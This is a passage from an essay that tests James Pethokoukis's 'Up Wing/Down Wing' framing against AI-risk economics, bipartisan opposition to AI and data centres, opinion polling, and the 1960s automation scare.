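Speed can also be harmful in the model. If the hazard is proportional to the pace of development raised to a power $\zeta$, doubling the pace multiplies the cumulative risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$, leaving policy aside. The risk halves at $\zeta = 0$, as in the illustration, and is unchanged at $\zeta = 1$. At $\zeta = 2$ it doubles, which lowers a 61 per cent chance of survival to about 37 per cent. If $\zeta$ is above one, running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. That seems plausible for AI if researchers need to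 study one system before they can build the next one safely, though nobody has measured it.

Another weakness of the wealth argument is that it assumes governments choose safety policy well. Carl Shulman, quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, criticised an early draft of the paper in 2020 for treating policy as one global decision that maximises people's welfare, when in practice rival countries and companies each make their own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology speeds up, and the chance of survival can fall to zero. Safety advocates who want a delay so that research can catch up are describing something like that case.

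The economists say in their slides that someone who cares only about survival should prefer faster AI if three conditions hold: AI will speed up technology across the board, the hazard doesn't rise much faster than the pace of development, and policymakers balance consumption against safety optimally. They add that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. They also write in the paper that it does not support Andreessen's apparent hostility to heavy regulation.

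The December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* shifts its emphasis to finding the growth rate that minimises risk. That rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". It may still be finite, so growth can be too fast, according to a passage from the revision quoted in *Strategy* (2026).

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach gloomier results in *The Economics of p(doom)*, finding that a typical person would spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction and in some cases would prefer that transformative AI never be developed. Pethokoukis answered them in March 2025, partly with Andreessen's argument that AI doesn't want anything. That argument doesn't settle much, because a system can cause harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, whether or not that counts as wanting.

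The model supports Pethokoukis's preference for targeted rules over a general slowdown of technology, but it gives him much less help against someone who wants to slow only the most advanced AI. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner himself rejects both "shut it all down" and "just go for it", and calls for a crash programme on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. This is a strongly Up Wing safety policy, based on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly.

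### One dial for all technology

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks there is a real risk that AI will kill everyone, tried to explain why intelligent supporters of progress argued so badly, in his view, against taking that risk seriously. He was writing about Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, and didn't mention Pethokoukis. He suggested that they picture a single dial for how freely a society lets people build and invent, covering housing, energy and AI alike, because they doubt that public debate can handle finer distinctions. On this view, warning of extinction turns the whole dial down, so people who worry only about AI count as opponents of progress, whatever they propose.

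Pethokoukis's scheme of "up" and "down" lends itself to this treatment, and he comes close to it in the August post. He draws finer distinctions in his policies, since he would handle a chatbot in a small business quite differently from an AI race with China.

Mowshowitz is a good test of the objection. He would like several dials, so that a country could build more houses, install more solar panels and ship goods freely between its ports while restraining chemical weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous. He suggests a trade in which people worried about extinction campaign harder for progress in housing, transport, energy, immigration, health care and science. In return, believers in the single dial would shift their efforts to those fields and leave extinction out of their public arguments. If there were only one dial, he would still turn it up as far as it was likely to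 go, even for AI, because he expects a prosperous and hopeful society to make better decisions about AI. This reasoning is close to the wealth effect in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Mowshowitz is clearly Up Wing by Pethokoukis's definition on agency, on risk in general and on whether growth can benefit nearly everyone. He shifts the burden of proof only for a few technologies that might kill very large numbers of people. If Musk counts as Up Wing despite calling AI an existential crisis, Mowshowitz should too.

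Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, is another example. In an interview with Pethokoukis, he called for faster permits, a modern electricity grid and a "regulatory jubilee", and expected AI to overwhelm the current process for approving drugs. He also wanted intensive oversight of the laboratories that build the most advanced models. He writes in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that people can doubt the usefulness of most AI regulation "and still favor oversight of the frontier labs".

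Ord, Miller, Mowshowitz and Hammond show that a person can fear AI without being Down Wing. Four examples can't establish how common such people are among safety advocates, and Pethokoukis may be right that free-market doomers are rare. But the objection holds even if they are a minority, as long as there are enough of them that calling their side "Down Wing" misdescribes people he would otherwise count as allies.

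### Whether narrow rules stay narrow

The best reply to Mowshowitz is that rules made for one danger tend to spread. Cowen made a version of this argument in March 2020, when Robin Hanson proposed a carefully limited experiment with deliberate Covid infection. Cowen replied that politics would filter the idea and let only very blunt messages through. An agency with the power to approve frontier models could extend its reach to ordinary software, and established companies might welcome an expensive process that new rivals couldn't afford. Pethokoukis himself warns that established companies could benefit in this way. The environmental laws of the 1970s, which he criticizes, now obstruct clean energy, and this gives him some reason to expect AI rules to spread too.

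The reply is strong, but it doesn't support every policy he prefers. *Ninety-five theses on AI* points out that rules based on use or risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, often cover far more than rules aimed at a specific technology. A rule that applies only above a threshold of computing power could exempt nearly every business. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold could cover more companies each year unless legislators kept raising it, and they might not.

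Leaving AI alone may not keep regulation narrow either. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* argues that visible disasters did more than environmental activists to stall nuclear power, and that accelerationists should therefore want to prevent an AI disaster. Japan's shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima fits that account well, though disasters can't explain every obstacle that reactors have met elsewhere. Pethokoukis has published a similar warning from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who told him in *The political economy of AI* (2025) that a serious harm from AI under the Trump administration could bring "very restrictive policy" once power changed hands. Leicht advised Republicans to make some effort to prevent one. Pethokoukis's report card might give some warning of such an accident, but a laboratory could publish an accurate report and release the model anyway.

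## Opposition to AI on the left and the right as a test of his claim

If the divide between Up Wing and Down Wing cuts across left and right, opponents of AI should come from both parties in similar numbers. They should also tend to be wary of other technologies, such as nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and self-driving cars.

The second prediction is harder to meet. New issues often divide both parties for a few years, until their leaders take sides, so a weak link between party and views on AI would fit almost any theory of politics. But only a general attitude to technology would make the same person suspicious of both chatbots and nuclear reactors.

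### Votes, bills and elections

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, briefly agreed to a weaker compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, then backed out and moved to delete the moratorium. Senators of both parties voted for deletion, but the margin exaggerates their agreement, because even Cruz voted for it once he had lost. A senator could also have voted that way to protect the powers of the states, without disliking AI.

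Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, are a better example, because both are openly hostile to the way companies are developing AI. In October 2025 Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Asia Times lists other signatories from both sides of American politics, including the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sanders went further in September 2026 and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

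The two demands differ. The 2025 statement would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it, so Bannon did not endorse a permanent ban. The bill may also reach further than its name suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

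Some writers on the right welcome the overlap. Day (2026) says in *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in The American Conservative, that the country "shouldn’t let polarization prevent careful thinking about this new technology". Pethokoukis is less enthusiastic about such alliances. He describes Compact, the magazine that published the conservative case for Sanders's pause, as devoted to "postliberal thought of the left and right", and quotes a Reason writer who accuses it of combining traditional morals with central planning.

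Sanders fits the second prediction quite well, since he wanted to stop renewing the licences of nuclear plants when he ran for president in 2016. Mullen fits it badly, because he once led a navy with dozens of nuclear-powered ships and it would be odd to call him an enemy of technology.

Voters could act on these views in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills blamed on data centres. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

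Pethokoukis had written in September that affordability, rather than AI, was most likely to be the big issue, and he seems to have been right, although the two are hard to separate when people complain about electricity bills. So the elections are consistent with his first prediction but weak evidence for it, because few people seem to have based their vote on AI.

### Data centres

Both parties are also split over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on them when Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had earlier wanted a three-year one, then toured the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign a stricter bill. A White House official replied that Democrats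 "want to stifle innovation" and weaken America against China.

The White House also has critics on its own side. Humans First, a group chaired by the longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer, protests against data centres and wants an "America First AI policy". Its spokesman, Chris Barron, who campaigned for Trump in 2016, told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand". It is unclear how many conservatives he speaks for. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, critics accuse it of being a front for the left, and a source told Axios that nobody in it has influence in the White House.

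Hochul fits the second prediction poorly. She was the first governor to halt data centres, but about a year earlier, in June 2025, she told New York's public power authority to develop a new nuclear plant of at least one gigawatt. That order makes her Up Wing by Pethokoukis's nuclear test.

### What the public thinks

Surveys support the first prediction more firmly than events in Washington do. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50 per cent among Republicans and those who lean Republican, and 51 per cent among Democrats. The parties differed more on regulation, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats having at least some trust in the United States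 to regulate AI well. Who was president probably explains much of that gap.

In another Pew survey from 2025, 59 per cent of adults favoured building more nuclear plants, with support at 69 per cent among Republicans and 52 per cent among Democrats. The parties differ by 17 points on nuclear power but by only one point on AI, which is hard to explain if both opinions come from a single attitude to technology. Pethokoukis could answer that views on climate change also influence views on energy and obscure the underlying attitude.

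Totals like these can't test the second prediction, because it is about individuals. If worry about AI were unrelated to views on nuclear power, about 30 per cent of adults would be both worried about AI and in favour of more reactors (half of 59 per cent). If Pethokoukis is right, the figure should be well below 30. A pollster could check by asking the same people both questions, ideally along with questions about gene editing and self-driving cars. That would test his scheme much better than another poll on AI alone.

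Gregory Conti (2026), a critic of AI, writes in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that "Americans do not care for artificial intelligence" and that their attitudes mostly run "from ambivalence to horror". He may be right about what people say, but a great many of them use AI anyway, and they don't seem to consider it a top political concern. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, citing Pew in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, notes that voters rank AI well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime.

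### The abundance movement

In 2022 Pethokoukis named Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who later co-wrote *Abundance*, as centre-left allies. Four years later he was worried about the people they associated with. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, published eighteen days after Sanders announced his bill, Pethokoukis (2026) says that people across the political spectrum are averse to the risk and disruption of "technology-driven market capitalism", and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable".

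This explanation suits Sanders, a lifelong critic of market capitalism, but he doesn't belong to the abundance movement. It suits Matthew Yglesias, a journalist close to the movement, much less well. He has argued for years for building more housing, and he also wants to change the rules for nuclear and solar power to make both easier to build. *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) discusses the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic who believed that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly had a real chance of causing human extinction. Yglesias admits that he first thought little of the news because he had long known the arguments, having hosted a podcast on AI safety in March 2021. A person can take this danger seriously without wanting a permanent ban, but it would be strange to attribute Yglesias's concern to a dislike of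 growth.

Any supporter of abundance who did call for a ban on superintelligence would be evidence against Pethokoukis's scheme, because they would be wary of AI but enthusiastic about reactors, apartment blocks and power lines. That combination should be rare if the second prediction is right. Pethokoukis could reply that anyone who wants such a ban was never really Up Wing, but then the prediction could not fail, because he would be using people's views on AI to decide which wing they belong to.

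Critics on the left, by contrast, say the abundance movement is too friendly to AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* cites Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and the software company Oracle before she launched a centrist group and aligned it with the abundance agenda. OpenAI spent just under $3 million on lobbying in 2025, and Oracle spent more than $11 million. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) describes a panel at which the moderator said Klein had written his part of *Abundance* to reunite progressives and Silicon Valley, while Thompson "nodded emphatically".

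Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, a magazine sympathetic to abundance, answered The New Republic in a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project. She points out that developers are having little trouble building data centres, unlike housing in the most expensive cities, so they don't need a movement to help them. This is a good reply to the charge that abundance exists to serve the AI industry, though New York's moratorium has weakened it. The lobbying money also doesn't show that the movement's writers are insincere.

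Both complaints can be partly true, since the movement agrees about housing and energy and has never had to agree about AI. The underlying disagreement is over whether AI is normal, a question Thompson (2026) asked that May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson starts from an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet. If they are right, the usual case for building more applies to AI as well. If AI is something else, a supporter of abundance can consistently make an exception for it.

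### Three Mile Island and public consent

Pethokoukis has a more practical reason to care about the public's mood. In late 2025, after Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding tool in a cyberattack, he argued in *How AI anxiety threatens a new age of progress* that modern technologies depend "as much on public consent as on clever engineering". There will be accidents, such as a rocket exploding or a patient in a gene-editing trial having an unexpected immune reaction. An Up Wing country treats an accident as feedback and keeps building, while a Down Wing country withdraws what he calls the technology's "social licence". He cites as a warning the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which, he says, America turned away from nuclear power.

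He is surely right that a frightened public can stop a technology, but Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it looks. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors several years before the accident, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident made a recovery in orders less likely.

The argument is also in tension with his rule that the burden of proof belongs on "the defender of stasis". If a technology needs public consent, its builders have to persuade people, who may refuse. Pethokoukis mostly treats consent as depending on whether a culture is confident or gloomy, and says less about what a company might do to deserve it. Bannon and the other signatories of the superintelligence statement agree with him that public consent matters, but unlike him, they want strong public support before anyone builds the technology.

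### The automation scare of the 1960s

Fear of losing work is one reason people might withhold consent, and Pethokoukis thinks Americans have been through this before. In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (2026), published the day before the midterms, he observes that "here again" unemployment is low while fears of automation are spiking, and suggests that history may have a lesson for the worriers.

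The outcome supports his claim. In 1964 a group of worried thinkers predicted that computers and self-regulating machines would create almost unlimited productive capacity with less and less need for human labour. According to Brookings' *For the last time robots do not cause unemployment*, the earnings of the median working-age man rose by about a third between 1964 and 2007, mostly in the 1960s, and median household income rose by about 75 per cent. Women's median earnings more than doubled after 1969.

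The parallel with low unemployment is weaker. Unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, during and after a recession, and in February 1961 Time magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless" about the 5.4 million people out of work (Conversable Economist, 2014). So the scare took hold when jobs were scarce, and people blamed machines for what was mostly a slump. The comparison works better for the mid-1960s, when unemployment had fallen and some of the fear remained. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0 per cent, so today's worriers can't be mistaking a recession for automation in the same way, and they mostly fear something that has not happened yet.

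The people who worried about automation in the past "got ahead of themselves", according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). ENIAC, the first computer in that account, weighed 30 tons and could store only twenty ten-digit numbers in 1946. One lesson is that an economy finds new work for people whom machines displace. Another is that the machines of the time could not do most of what people feared. Pethokoukis's argument depends on the first lesson, because the second gives little reassurance when AI already does a good deal of professional work.

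The automation scare also fits poorly with his picture of the past. It fell in the middle of the good years before the Great Downshift, which, in The New Atlantis's summary of his book, included Disneyland's Tomorrowland, the founding of NASA and *The Jetsons*. Americans worried about machines taking their jobs while they paid for the Apollo programme, so a society can evidently be anxious about one technology and ambitious about another. This should reassure Pethokoukis about the present, because fear of automation did not stop that generation from building. But it is one more reason to doubt that attitudes to different technologies go together.

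### Other explanations

Saunders maps the same politics differently, on a chart with economic views running from left to right, social views from top to bottom, and a line separating the two parties. In 1960 the line was nearly vertical, because the parties disagreed mainly about economics. It turned as cultural issues became more important, and by 2024 it was almost horizontal, with educated cosmopolitans on the Democratic side and populists on the Republican side. Saunders says education now predicts which side a person is on better than income, race or religion.

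In 2026 Saunders adds a second line for AI, at right angles to the first, so that it divides both parties. He puts Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and the former antitrust regulator Lina Khan on the anti-AI side among Democrats, and Bannon, Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley among Republicans. The other side includes Democrats such as Gavin Newsom and the New York legislator Alex Bores, and Republicans such as JD Vance and Marc Andreessen. This looks a lot like Pethokoukis's divide with a narrower label. Saunders notes that he is mapping politicians, donors and activists, and that voters may divide differently.

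He also warns that the critics on each side share an opponent more than a policy programme. Khan challenged mergers. Hawley's bills deal with TikTok and the legal immunity of online platforms, while Sanders worries mainly about workers losing their jobs. The pro-AI side is just as mixed. Bores sponsored New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, and Andreessen's allies fought hard against it. McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides, which seems closer to the truth.

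Saunders expects voters to sort themselves eventually, with people who hold consistent views on technology, regulation and displacement moving to the party whose leaders share them. If they did, views on AI would closely follow party and Pethokoukis's first prediction would fail. His larger idea might still prove right, because the parties would then be organised around something like Up Wing and Down Wing.

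In Slow Boring's *The data center backlash isn’t just NIMBYism*, Yglesias answers a reader who suspects that opposition to data centres is ordinary NIMBYism ("not in my back yard"), like the local campaigns against solar panels, batteries and apartment blocks. Yglesias partly agrees, but he doubts that local costs explain why people would want a statewide ban, since most of them live hours away from any given site. Electricity prices affect a wider area, but a state could deal with those by allowing only the data centres that leave other customers better off. He thinks support for a ban must also come from many people's doubts about whether advancing AI is a good idea at all, whereas even the strongest opponents of a new apartment block agree that people need somewhere to live.

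This gives Pethokoukis some support. Communities that fight data centres, solar farms and apartments alike behave as he says Down Wingers do, and Yglesias complains that many people in the West are nostalgic for an age of rapid building and want to outlaw building now. But Yglesias's account also implies that doubts about AI are a separate factor, and that a person who has them might not have similar doubts about housing or energy. This resembles the distinction Pethokoukis drew in August 2026 between local residents and activists, except that Yglesias finds general doubts about AI among ordinary voters too.

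Opponents themselves tend to explain their opposition as distrust of corporate power. Gay Nicholson, president of the environmental group Sustainable Finger Lakes, asked Hochul not to leave small towns "at the mercy of an extractive industry" that enriches itself at their expense. She is objecting to who benefits and who is harmed, and someone could object to a coal mine for the same reason. The progressives and libertarians whom Axios describes working together against AI surveillance are also worried about power, including the government's.

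The polling on this is mixed. Saunders reports a November 2025 survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. In August 2024 another Democratic firm, Slingshot Strategies, asked voters what the Federal Trade Commission should work on. Data security had 87 per cent support, while suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp had 29 per cent. Voters seem to want protection from particular harms more than they want the companies broken up. So distrust of corporations probably explains the views of activists and regulators better than those of the average voter.

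These explanations overlap, and Yglesias thinks the worries reinforce one another, but changing one thing at a time should help tell them apart. If opposition is about local costs, it should fade when a data centre lowers its neighbours' bills. If it is about corporate power, people should mind less when a public university owns the computers. A general Down Wing attitude would best explain opponents who would still object in both cases, provided they also objected to the new reactor.
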